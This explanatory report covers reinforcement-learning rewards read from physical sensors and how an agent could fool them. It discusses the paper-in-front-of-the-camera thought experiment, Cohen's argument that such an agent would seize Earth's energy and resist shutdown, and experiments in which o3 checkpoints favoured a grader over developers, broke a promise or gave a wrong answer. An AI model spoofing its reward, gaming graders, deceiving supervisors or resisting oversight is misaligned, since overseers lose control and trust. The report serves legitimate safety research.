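# Rewards read from physical sensors, and how a printed image can fool a reward camera

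## How a camera becomes a source of reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. That number usually comes from other software, but in some systems it comes from a physical instrument, such as a thermometer or a camera pointed at a screen. The program then learns from the instrument's readings, even when they are wrong. For example, a camera that reads a score from a display may read the same score from a sheet of paper in front of the lens. Researchers have asked whether a learning program would discover this, whether it would come to prefer the paper to the real score, and what its designers could do about it.

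The program that learns is called the agent. At each step it receives an observation, which is information about its surroundings, and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the agent one objective, which is to maximize its total reward over the long run.

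An agent that controls the heater in a cold room might observe the temperature and the time of day, choose between "heater on" and "heater off", and receive a reward equal to the number of degrees the room warmed in the last minute. At first it chooses more or less at random. Minutes with the heater on tend to bring higher rewards, so the learning algorithm makes "on" more likely, without anyone having to tell the agent what a heater is.

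Learning algorithms credit an action with the total of the rewards that follow it, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, often giving later rewards less weight. An agent that counted only the next reward would treat a heater as useless, because a heater may need several minutes before it warms anything. The agent also has to keep trying actions whose results it does not yet know, which researchers call exploration. Through exploration, an agent can find both good and bad strategies that its designers never thought of.

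What the agent learns then depends on that number. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that rewards must indicate what the designers want done. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. In that case the designers chose the wrong thing to reward, but with a physical sensor they can also choose the right thing and measure it wrongly.

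### From a variable to a measurement

In a simulated game, the reward is a variable. The program keeps the score in memory and passes each change to the learning algorithm. The temperature of a simulated room is likewise a number in the program, so reading it doesn't depend on a thermometer that could fail. *REALab* (2020), a paper on a simulation platform for studying interference with feedback, points out that the usual test environments and the mathematical framework behind them assume that the agent cannot influence the feedback function. An agent trained in such an environment has no opportunity to interfere with its reward, so its good behaviour there is no evidence about what it would do if it had the opportunity.

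A real room contains no such variable, so someone has to install a thermometer. The textbook counts whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensing hardware, so the thermometer belongs there too. The agent must also be unable to change the reward computation arbitrarily, because that computation defines the task. This rule is sensible, but it still lets the agent influence the reward, because the agent's actions affect the environment. A robot that cannot set the reward to any number it likes may still be able to raise the thermometer's reading by holding a lamp next to it.

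The *true reward* is how good the situation is by the designers' standard, such as how warm the room really is. The *observed reward* is the number the learning algorithm receives, and it is the only one of the two that the algorithm responds to. The *reward channel* is every physical and computational step that turns the state of the world into the observed reward.

### Physical Atari

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari video games with a real joystick and gets both its view of the game and its reward through a camera. The work comes from Keen Technologies, an AI company, and the paper's five authors include Sutton, the textbook's co-author.

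The apparatus runs the games at 60 frames per second on a small computer with a five-inch screen. A robot uses three motors to push an ordinary Atari joystick and its fire button. An off-the-shelf webcam points at the screen and sends its pictures to a desktop computer, where the agent runs. The desktop computer has no data cable to the game, so it has to get the score from the webcam's pictures.

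To convey the reward, the designers draw AprilTags on the screen beside the game. An AprilTag is a square black-and-white pattern, similar to a QR code but simpler, that represents an identification number. AprilTags are often printed on paper and stuck to objects. Four tags, numbered 0 to 3, mark the corners of the screen so that software can find the game picture and straighten it even if the camera is at an angle. Two more tags on the right-hand side carry the reward. The upper one gives its value: tag 10 means 0, tag 11 means 1 and tag 12 means −1.

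A change in the lower tag marks a new reward event, a signal that a wired connection would not need. If the agent scores two points in quick succession, the upper tag shows 11 both times, which looks the same on camera as one point that stays on the screen a little longer. The lower tag therefore cycles through 15, 16 and 17, advancing each time a nonzero reward occurs and otherwise staying the same.

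Each turn of the training loop begins with a camera frame. The software finds the tags, crops the game picture and extracts the reward. The agent uses the picture to choose an action, the robot moves the joystick, and the learning algorithm updates the policy. Javed and colleagues trained the agent on six games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo), with at least four runs of five and a half hours per game. The runs totaled nearly 145 hours without human intervention, and the agent learned on all six games.

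### Where the number can go wrong

The same apparatus serves for a walk along the channel, since the designers had to deal with trouble at almost every link.

The channel starts with the state of the world, here the state of the game. An error can enter before the camera is involved, if the display shows something other than what the designers care about. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth far more points than a pellet, but three reward tags cannot show that difference. Although Atari researchers often simplify scores this way on purpose, an agent that maximises the simplified reward is not quite maximising the score.

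Light from the screen must then reach the camera. Glare or a shadow on the screen can wash out a tag, and an object in the way can hide the tag or send its own light to the camera in place of the screen's. The lens and sensor then turn the light into a picture. A camera that keeps refocusing or adjusting its exposure will produce different pictures of an unchanged screen, so Javed and colleagues set the focus and exposure by hand and left them fixed.

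The camera image may be late or incomplete. The webcam takes 30 pictures a second of a screen that changes 60 times a second, so some screen frames never reach the computer. The lower tag helps with this, because a jump from 15 to 17 would mean an event was missed. The designers also chose a camera that streams uncompressed video, which cuts the delay, and gave the capture software its own thread so that the newest frame is always ready.

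After that, a *reading program* turns the image into a number. In Physical Atari this is a tag detector; elsewhere it may be a text reader, or a neural network that estimates from a picture how well a robot has done its job. Reading programs can miss something in the image or detect something that isn't there. A more basic limit is that the pattern a tag detector recognises is the same whether it appears on the right screen, on another screen or on paper.

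The result sits in the computer's memory as an ordinary number. As with any software, a bug or a flipped sign can corrupt it, and an agent with enough access can overwrite it. Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent that seeks to maximise reward may have an incentive to tamper with the program that computes it or with that program's output. They treat this separately from tampering with the program's input. Placing a false image in front of the lens is input tampering, and it requires no access to the computer.

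The last step is the learning update, where even a correct reward can do harm if it arrives late. Javed and colleagues measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds between a marker appearing on the screen and the robot's response at the joystick, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. A reward may therefore belong to an action the agent took several frames earlier. Their algorithm credits each action with the rewards from the next twelve frames, plus an estimate of later rewards. Those twelve frames last 0.4 seconds, more than twice the measured delay.

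### Noise, and errors the agent can cause

Most of these faults are only a nuisance. The earlier example of the cold room, which has no camera, shows which ones are more serious.

Suppose the thermometer is noisy, and its readings scatter around the real temperature by about half a degree. A single reading may make the heater seem much more or less effective than it is, but the errors are as often high as low, so they average out. If readings have a typical error of σ, the average of n independent readings has a typical error of σ/√n. Here, that is half a degree after one trial and a twentieth of a degree after a hundred. Reinforcement learning already allows for this kind of noise. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, notes that rewards may be partly random, and that an agent must then try each action many times to estimate its reward reliably.

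A constant error does even less damage, because a thermometer that always reads two degrees high shows the same rise in temperature as a perfect one. The heater therefore still gets the correct amount of credit for the rise.

Suppose the agent also has a movable arm and a lamp. If it holds the lamp to the thermometer, the reading climbs ten degrees in a minute while the room stays cold. This error does not average out, because it occurs whenever the agent performs the action and at no other time. After a hundred trials, the agent very precisely estimates the lamp's reward at ten degrees. The heater raises the reading by perhaps one degree in the same minute, so the agent prefers the lamp. More data usually reduces the effect of noise, but here it makes the agent more certain of the wrong conclusion.

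How often a sensor is wrong matters less than how its errors depend on the agent's actions. An agent can still learn a good policy from a sensor that is wrong at random one time in five, but it may fail to learn one from a sensor that is wrong only once in ten thousand readings if it can learn to produce that error at will.

People seem to have used the same trick on a real thermometer. The betting website Polymarket reportedly settled its bets on the temperature in Paris by a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. That sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April 2026, according to *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* (Mealha, 2026). DL News dates a second spike to 15 April, when one trader turned a $119 bet into a profit of $21,398, as reported in Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).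 An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump, and the national weather service filed a complaint, citing physical findings on the instrument. The suspicion is that somebody heated the sensor to win a bet. The popular theory involves a hair dryer, but nobody had confirmed it, and the police were still investigating when these reports appeared.

An agent might ignore such a trick if doing the intended task earned more reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested something close to this in a simulated grid world, where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned a reward for reaching the goal and a bonus for relieving three simulated "needs" that grew over time. In some runs, one otherwise idle action reset the needs to zero, and the agent collected the bonus for that as well.

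The bonus at each step equals the drop in the combined level of the needs, so the total over an episode is the starting level minus the final one. That total can never exceed the starting level, which was 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route to the goal that earned well above 0.75 in total. The best possible policy presses the reset once or twice and then finishes the task. Yet agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned the task in every run.

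The agents in Metoyer's failed runs chose actions almost at random rather than learning to cheat consistently, so the result shows an easy source of reward disrupting one standard learning algorithm. The experiment was also a simulation with tampering built in as a single button, whereas a robot would have to discover a lamp for itself. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that an error the agent can control is harmless as long as the intended behavior earns more reward.

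Physical Atari avoids this problem by limiting what its agent can do. The agent has eighteen actions, all combinations of joystick direction and fire button, so it cannot move the camera, cover the screen or put anything in front of the lens. Javed and colleagues report no spoofing (placing a false signal in front of the sensor), but their robot had no way to attempt it. The 145 hours are good evidence that a camera can carry a reward reliably, but they don't show what an agent with a free arm would learn.

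### Rewards from the world at large

Some researchers want agents to learn from measurements far more widely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that learning from human judgements limits how good AI systems can become, because human raters mark down strategies whose merits they cannot see. They propose "grounded" rewards that come from the consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant might learn from the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and a science agent from measured levels of carbon dioxide. Each of these needs an instrument or a record, so each has its own reward channel.

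Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine many signals into a reward based on what the user has asked for, rather than having the agent pursue a single measurement. If the user asks to "improve my fitness", the reward might be a function of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback then adjusts the combination over time. If the agent starts to pursue a number in a way that worries people, their concern changes the reward before much harm is done. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they notice someone gaming the system, and they concede that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

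Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give such agents safe motivations, thinks the plan fails. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he finds a way to cheat each of the proposed signals. If "steps taken" means steps registered on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It can bribe or threaten whoever administers the Spanish exam. If the user's approval is part of the reward, it can force the user to approve. In his view, a system that chooses among a hundred such signals, which he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit", does not help if every mixture of them rewards something dangerous.

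Byrnes invites Silver and Sutton to write down any reward function and promises to show how an agent could game it, but this does not prove that no good one exists. Byrnes also admits guessing how the adjustable reward would work, since the proposal describes it only briefly. But the point about feedback seems right, and it does not depend on the more alarming examples. User feedback also reaches the agent through a channel, such as a button, a microphone or a camera pointed at the user's face. It can correct a faulty step counter only while the agent cannot control the feedback.

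The two sides differ most over timing. Byrnes accepts that watching an agent, switching it off and repairing its reward works well today, and expects this to keep working for a while. Byrnes thinks it will break down once an agent plans well enough to foresee the repair and treat it as an obstacle. Silver and Sutton expect correction to keep pace with the agent, partly because an agent that must act in the physical world can learn only as fast as the world responds.

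## The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

Byrnes expects trouble from agents that can foresee their own repair, but foresight alone does not explain why an agent would interfere with its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) address this question in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that, under a handful of assumptions, a very capable agent would tamper with its reward channel even if its designers had chosen exactly the right thing to reward. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, discussed the argument at length on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

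The argument starts with an imaginary magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1. The box is never wrong. Its owners want an AI agent to raise the number, so they point a camera at the display and run the pictures through a text reader, a program that recognizes the characters in an image. The agent receives the resulting number as its reward.

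Making the box magic sets aside the problem of a badly chosen reward, like the one for capturing chess pieces. Researchers call the misbehaviour that such rewards cause specification gaming, a term Cohen dislikes because it suggests that more careful thought would have prevented the trouble. Nobody could improve on the magic box as a specification, but its number still has to reach the agent through physical equipment.

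The podcast's hosts asked why the owners could not simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that a sentence must first be turned into a rule for choosing actions, and that he had seen no convincing proposal for doing this, although he did not think it impossible. Language models now follow written instructions well, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards, which also need a source.

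### Two hypotheses that fit the same past

After running for a while, the agent has a record of its actions, observations and rewards. To choose its next actions well, it needs some idea of what the reward depends on. The reward might equal the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation. Or the reward might equal the number in the camera's image, which he calls the proximal model because the image is closer to that computation. This report uses the terms *distal hypothesis* and *proximal hypothesis*.

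As long as nothing comes between the box and the lens, the two numbers are the same, so both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received. More experience of the same kind does not help the agent tell them apart. Suppose the agent starts by giving the distal hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the proximal hypothesis 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies each probability by how likely the new reading would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Each ordinary reading is equally likely under both hypotheses, so after a million of them the probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1.

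To tell the hypotheses apart, the agent has to make the two numbers differ. It can do this by writing a 1 on a sheet of paper and putting the paper between the box and the camera.

| | Number on the box | Number in the camera's image | Reward under the distal hypothesis | Reward under the proximal hypothesis | Reward the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
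| Paper in front of the lens | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The text reader detects a 1 in the picture, and the learning algorithm treats it as ordinary reward. Under the distal hypothesis, the agent should have received 0.4, so a single result refutes that hypothesis if the equipment is perfectly reliable. If a 1 could also appear by accident one time in a hundred, the result raises the probability of the proximal hypothesis from 0.1 to about 0.92, and a second such result raises it above 0.999.

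This reasoning has a small gap. The paper blocks the agent's view of the box through that camera, so the box may have changed to 1 at the same moment. That is unlikely, because holding up a piece of paper would probably not make the world perfect. The agent can also repeat the test with 0.7 and then 0.2 written on the paper, and find that the reward matches the number on the paper each time.

The agent has learned something true rather than been fooled. When one of the hosts asked where the reward was really coming from, Cohen answered that both descriptions are equally correct as long as nothing interrupts the channel. Once something does, only the description based on the camera's image still predicts the reward. The box affects the reward only through that image, and changing the image affects the reward whatever the box displays, so no version of the paper test could favour the distal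 hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues explain the general point in terms of a message and the thing it refers to. A designer sends a large reward to indicate that the world is in a good state, and the agent may conclude that sending the reward was the designer's goal. No later observation can refute this, because anything more the designers send is another message.

The channel continues past the camera's image. The reward also equals the number the text reader outputs and the number in a particular memory cell. A sheet of paper cannot separate these from the image, because all three change together. To tell them apart, the agent would have to interfere with a cable or the computer's memory. The owners of the box have little reason to care which one the agent settles on, because none of them is the state of the world.

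Cohen took the words "distal" and "proximal" from what philosophers call the problem of distal content. A frog snaps at a passing fly. Some state of its brain reliably occurs both when a fly goes by and when a small dark shape crosses its retina. Most people would like to say the brain state is about the fly, but if a brain state is about whatever reliably causes it, there seems to be no reason to pick the fly rather than the shape on the retina. In the thought experiment, the reward corresponds to the brain state, the box to the fly, and the camera's image to the shape on the retina.

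Some philosophers argue that the frog's brain state is about flies rather than shapes on the retina, since frogs have it because it helped their ancestors eat flies. The owners of the box could likewise argue that the reward is about the box, because they installed the camera to track it. That may settle what the reward *means*, but it does not help them, because an agent that maximises reward has to predict what reward it will receive, and the camera's purpose makes no difference to that prediction.

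### What a test is worth

A reward-maximising agent will test a hypothesis only when it expects the test to gain more reward than it loses, not out of curiosity. An example with invented numbers illustrates when this happens.

Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.1, currently receives 0.4 per step, and has 100 steps left. Testing takes one step. In the worst case the agent receives nothing during that step, which costs it 0.4. If the proximal hypothesis turns out to be true, the agent can leave the paper in place and receive 1 instead of 0.4 on each of the other 99 steps. The expected gain is

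0.1 × (1 − 0.4) × 99 ≈ 5.9,

or almost fifteen times the highest possible cost. The agent should run the test even though it thinks the proximal hypothesis is probably false.

In general, the test is worthwhile when *p*(1 − *r*)(*n* − 1) is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of the proximal hypothesis, *r* is the current reward, *n* is the number of steps left and *c* is the reward the agent may lose by testing. With one step left, the test uses up the remaining time, so the agent gains nothing and may lose 0.4. With two steps left, the expected gain is 0.06, far less than the possible loss. With these numbers, the test is worthwhile only when at least eight steps remain.

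A short horizon can therefore offer protection, and Cohen agrees that an agent concerned only with its next few rewards would have less reason to experiment. But it protects only if the agent has to give up reward to run the test. If the paper is already in the agent's hand and the test step earns reward as usual, the expected reward for holding it up is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. This is more than 0.4, so even an agent with a single step left would do better to try it.

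### The assumptions, and the chess player

The calculation assumes that the agent considers a proximal hypothesis, gives it a reasonable probability and plans accordingly. Cohen states these assumptions and says which ones he expects to fail.

First, the agent must be able to form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person could. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out what earns points and the rest to earn them. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that did not test several explanations of its reward would fail at certain tasks. If people can think of the proximal hypothesis, such an agent presumably can too. This seems right for an agent that must work out new goals, but much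 less certain for one that does a single familiar job, and Cohen accepts that a narrow task may need no such reasoning.

The agent must also plan rationally when it is uncertain, which includes recognising when information is worth the effort of getting it. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents like this, but he does not think this is inevitable. He has designed an idealised, very pessimistic agent that would not run the test.

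Another assumption is that the agent does not consider the distal hypothesis vastly more plausible from the start. Cohen gives an example where this assumption fails, a chess program that receives a reward whenever it wins. Its distal hypothesis is that winning at chess brings reward. Its proximal hypothesis would have to be something like "there is a planet with a computer on it that is simulating a game of chess, and reward arrives when the computer registers a win." Nothing in the program's experience requires a planet or a computer to explain it, so the proximal hypothesis is far more complicated and explains nothing extra.

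Complexity matters because learning systems generally favour simple explanations. In one common formal treatment, each extra bit needed to write down a hypothesis halves its starting probability. Thirty extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a billion, and describing a planet with a computer on it surely takes more than thirty. With *p* at one in a billion and five steps left, the earlier formula gives an expected gain of about two billionths of a unit of reward. The chess program also has no obvious way to run a test, since it can only move pieces. At most it could try to send onlookers a message through its pawn moves.

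By contrast, a robot in a room with a camera may already need to know, to do its job, that cameras exist, that objects block the view and that computers process pictures. The proximal hypothesis then requires hardly any additional description. The Atari-playing robot falls in between, since its reward passes through a real camera but it has little reason to learn about cameras or paper. As agents take on broader work, they have to learn more about the kind of equipment that delivers their rewards, and this assumption becomes harder to avoid.

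I would not rest too much on low probabilities, however.

An agent with a long enough future would find it worthwhile to test even a one-in-a-billion hypothesis, if the test reduces its reward by no more than 0.4. With the numbers above, that future is about 670 million steps, or under nine months at thirty decisions a second. The chess program doesn't tamper with its reward because the hypothesis is implausible and the program also can't test it without losing much reward.

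Designers could try to complicate the proximal hypothesis, for instance by showing the agent some false readings and pressing a button to mark them as false, but the button's signal also has to reach the agent somehow.

The last condition for the paper test is that the agent loses little by experimenting. Cohen thinks this very likely, because an agent with many possible actions and great ingenuity can usually find such an experiment. But people may be watching, and a robot that holds a sheet of paper in front of its own reward camera is likely to attract attention, which might lead the owners to switch it off for good. In the 100-step example, a 12% chance of this is enough to cancel the whole benefit of the test. The agent would then need a more discreet experiment or an accident. For example, a technician might happen to walk past the camera carrying a page with a number on it, which would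 give the agent the same information without a test.

### From a sheet of paper to a fortress

If all these assumptions hold, the agent tries the paper and then aims at the number in the camera's image. Cohen and his co-authors go further and conclude that such an agent would leave people without the energy they need to survive.

Cohen and Hutter explain this step in an article that The Decoder republished in 2022. Once there is a 1 in front of the camera, the agent cannot increase its reward per step, but it can make the 1 more likely to stay there. An asteroid might hit the camera, cosmic rays might damage it, or people might take the paper away. Using more energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

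The podcast hosts wondered whether anything would bother to defend itself against a comet. Cohen replied that people feel it is wasteful to use huge amounts of energy on a tiny risk, but nobody has built that feeling into the agent. Suppose the agent receives one unit of reward per second and plans for a million years. Reducing the chance of losing everything from one in a million to one in ten million then raises its expected reward by about 28 million units, and its objective includes no penalty for the energy used.

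The University of Oxford's public summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes a version without a box. The agent receives reward when its camera detects a human smile, so it glues a printed photograph of a smiling person onto the sensor. It might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. The summary compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that the agent's habit would not impair its ability to plan.

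This conclusion also assumes that some course of action available to the agent would give it that much power, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents, such as people, at any contest it is possible to win. The agent must also count rewards far into the future. An agent that stops counting rewards after an hour gains nothing from a fortress that takes years to build.

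One host suggested that an agent clever enough to build comet defences would find it easier to change a line of its own code to set its reward to the maximum. Cohen accepted that some agents might do this, but said it would not be enough for long, because anyone could switch the computer off the next day. An agent that planned ahead would therefore still have reason to secure the computer.

Cohen also doesn't think that the owners could rely on other AI systems to guard the camera. Guards that also learn from reward would have the same reason to seize their own reward channels. A much more capable agent could promise to keep their rewards at the maximum forever if they stayed out of its way, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. This argument applies only to guards that themselves satisfy the earlier assumptions. A simple alarm that detects paper in front of a lens doesn't learn from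 reward, so the same offer wouldn't work on it, although a capable agent might find another way around it.

Without the assumptions about power, the claim is far more modest. A capable agent with a free arm would probably try putting the paper in front of the camera, and would leave it there if it could get away with it. Its owners would have an expensive robot that does no useful work, but they could take the paper away. Cohen doubts there is much middle ground between this and catastrophe. An agent that cannot overpower its owners should expect them to shut it down if it does anything that looks bad, so tampering would be a poor way to maximise its long-term reward.

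That is reassuring about what such an agent would do today. But an agent that leaves the camera alone because its owners are watching behaves just like one that believes the distal hypothesis, so the owners could not tell from its good behaviour which kind of agent they had.

Cohen considers the catastrophic outcome likely in practice if the assumptions hold, and says that the argument turns uncertainty about the future into uncertainty about those assumptions. Much of that uncertainty is about the assumptions concerning power. The thought experiment clearly explains why an agent would prefer the paper, but it contains no comparable explanation of how an agent would gain control of the world's energy. Cohen also says that agents advanced enough for the argument to apply might be as much as 80 years away, though he does not think this particularly likely.

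### Turner's objection

So far the agent has been a reward maximiser by definition. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, denies that training with rewards generally produces one. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the magic box example, such an agent would choose a bad world where the camera sees a 1 on a sheet of paper over a good world where the agent receives no reward.

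Turner's argument concerns what reward does inside a learning algorithm. A 2023 note limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions followed by reward become more likely. The network need not represent reward, and the agent does not predict the results of different plans and pick the one with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. After enough presses, the robot is good at putting trash away. Suppose it later learns that the button has been changing its behaviour. It could press the button itself, but Turner asks why it would. Training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, but it had no thoughts about the button to strengthen. A robot that cares about trash might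 even avoid the button, because pressing it could make the robot care about buttons instead and leave the trash on the floor.

Turner disputes the common reply that training, because it selects for agents that get a lot of reward, must eventually select for agents that pursue it. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours pursuing red things as much as pursuing reward. Turner also points to evolution, which selected our ancestors for the number of their descendants but did not produce people who care about that above all else.

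Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly enough. Turner thinks no sensible agent in the real world would explore that thoroughly. An agent that had to try every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

The objection is strongest when the agent has never tampered with its reward. If a robot accidentally knocks a sheet of paper in front of the camera and its reward jumps to 1, a policy-gradient algorithm will make that movement more likely, just as it would with the lamp and the thermometer, even if the robot has no hypothesis about reward. Turner accepts this point for the button, and recommends keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. It is harder to keep a robot away from a camera in an open room.

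Turner also concedes that intelligent agents will probably place some value on reward, though less than on other things, and that the choice of algorithm might matter. Turner had not yet analysed what happens when developers start from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, devised by Hutter, one of Cohen's co-authors. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but objects that nobody has shown that real training leads to anything like it.

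### Cohen's reply

When the hosts of Hear This Idea raised Turner's objection, Cohen suggested doing without the word "reward" for a moment. In the series of unfamiliar video games, the agent cannot know in advance what it should be trying to do. It has to find out from something it observes, most likely the score, and it treats that observation as evidence about its goal. The observation reaches the agent through physical equipment, which the agent may be able to interfere with.

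The same goes for a chatbot that judges its work by whether the user says something like "perfect, that's great". Cohen would call this an agent that starts out strongly convinced that reward comes from hearing those words. It might still consider it possible that reward depends on the sound reaching the microphone, which a recording could produce just as well as a satisfied user could.

Cohen thinks part of the disagreement is only about language. Where Turner would say that a chess program simply wants to win at chess, Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes from winning. He prefers his description because it draws attention to how strong the conviction has to be, and so to the cases where an agent might not have it. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could become far better than any person at obtaining reward without in some sense trying to.

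Cohen regards evolution as a slow, clumsy and unfinished optimiser. It can act only on what happens to real organisms. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for evolution to shape how people respond to them, although a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would be very interested in them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could train its policy on imagined situations like this before they occurred.

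Cohen's reply seems strong for agents that have to discover new goals while they work. It is weaker for an agent that learns one task, stops learning and never sees another reward. That agent could go on putting trash away for years without considering what its designers had been measuring. Even an agent that does look for evidence of its goal might look in the user's instructions and ignore a score. The video game argument shows that some observation must serve as evidence of the goal, but it does not show that this observation will be the reward signal, because that depends on what training produces.

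### Testing trained models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained with an automated grader, a program that scores a model's answers. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, investigated whether the models were pursuing high scores from the grader or what users and developers wanted. As with the box and the camera, the two usually coincide, so ordinary behaviour cannot show which one a model is pursuing.

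Their solution resembles the paper test, except that the experimenters carry it out on the model. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of programming and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write some code. *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses the style that its documents say the grader rewards, and *R*₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, which its documents say users prefer. A large positive value of *R*₁ − *R*₂ means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

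The documents have to show that the grader's taste differs from somebody else's. If they described only the grader's taste, a model might adopt the style because it assumed users would like it too. The documents also never show a model acting on its beliefs, because a model that read them could copy the behavior.

The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They tested three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the later models had not just become more responsive to what they read about authorities in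 general.

Another experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could not complete its programming task without it. When the documents indicated that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the documents reversed these preferences. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

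In the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example for effect, so it is weak evidence of how often models do this. The post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a comparable trend, in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as capability training continued.

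There is some reason to trust the method. Højmark and colleagues also tested it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap for a second cheating model rose much less, from 2 points to 15. The method was less successful with a model the team had deliberately trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that this training had not fully worked. The main trend also comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short.

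These results count against the simplest reading of Turner's argument, on which training strengthens a model's pursuit of the task without directing it toward the source of the reward. By late in the run, the o3 checkpoints distinguished what the grader would reward from what the developers wanted, and often acted on the former. Language models may be especially prone to this because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. The finding may therefore not apply to a robot that learns from scratch, though it might apply to one whose software starts from a language model.

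But none of the models met Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The model that broke its promise did so to complete the task, which it believed the grader would reward. Nobody offered it a high score for leaving the task undone, which would be the equivalent of the sheet of paper. The measurements also don't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

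They also leave the long-term part of Cohen's argument untested. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the current task or conversation. Such a model could break a promise to pass a test this afternoon but have no reason to protect its camera from long-term threats such as comets.

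## True reward and observed reward as a formal model

The o3 experiments concern what a trained model pursues. The owners of a reward camera also need to know how much true reward they lose when the reading is wrong, and whether another kind of agent would lose less. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formulates these questions mathematically. Hutter, one of its five authors, later worked with Cohen on the argument about reward tampering.

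The model is based on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions. A transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

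Everitt and colleagues split the reward in two. In a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, each state s has a true reward, Ṙ(s), between 0 and 1. A *corruption function*, C, turns this into the number that reaches the agent:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The corruption function C_s depends on the state s because a reward channel can work in one state and fail in another. C_s(r) = r in states where the channel works. If a sheet of paper with a 1 on it covers the lens, C_s(r) = 1 whatever the true reward r is.

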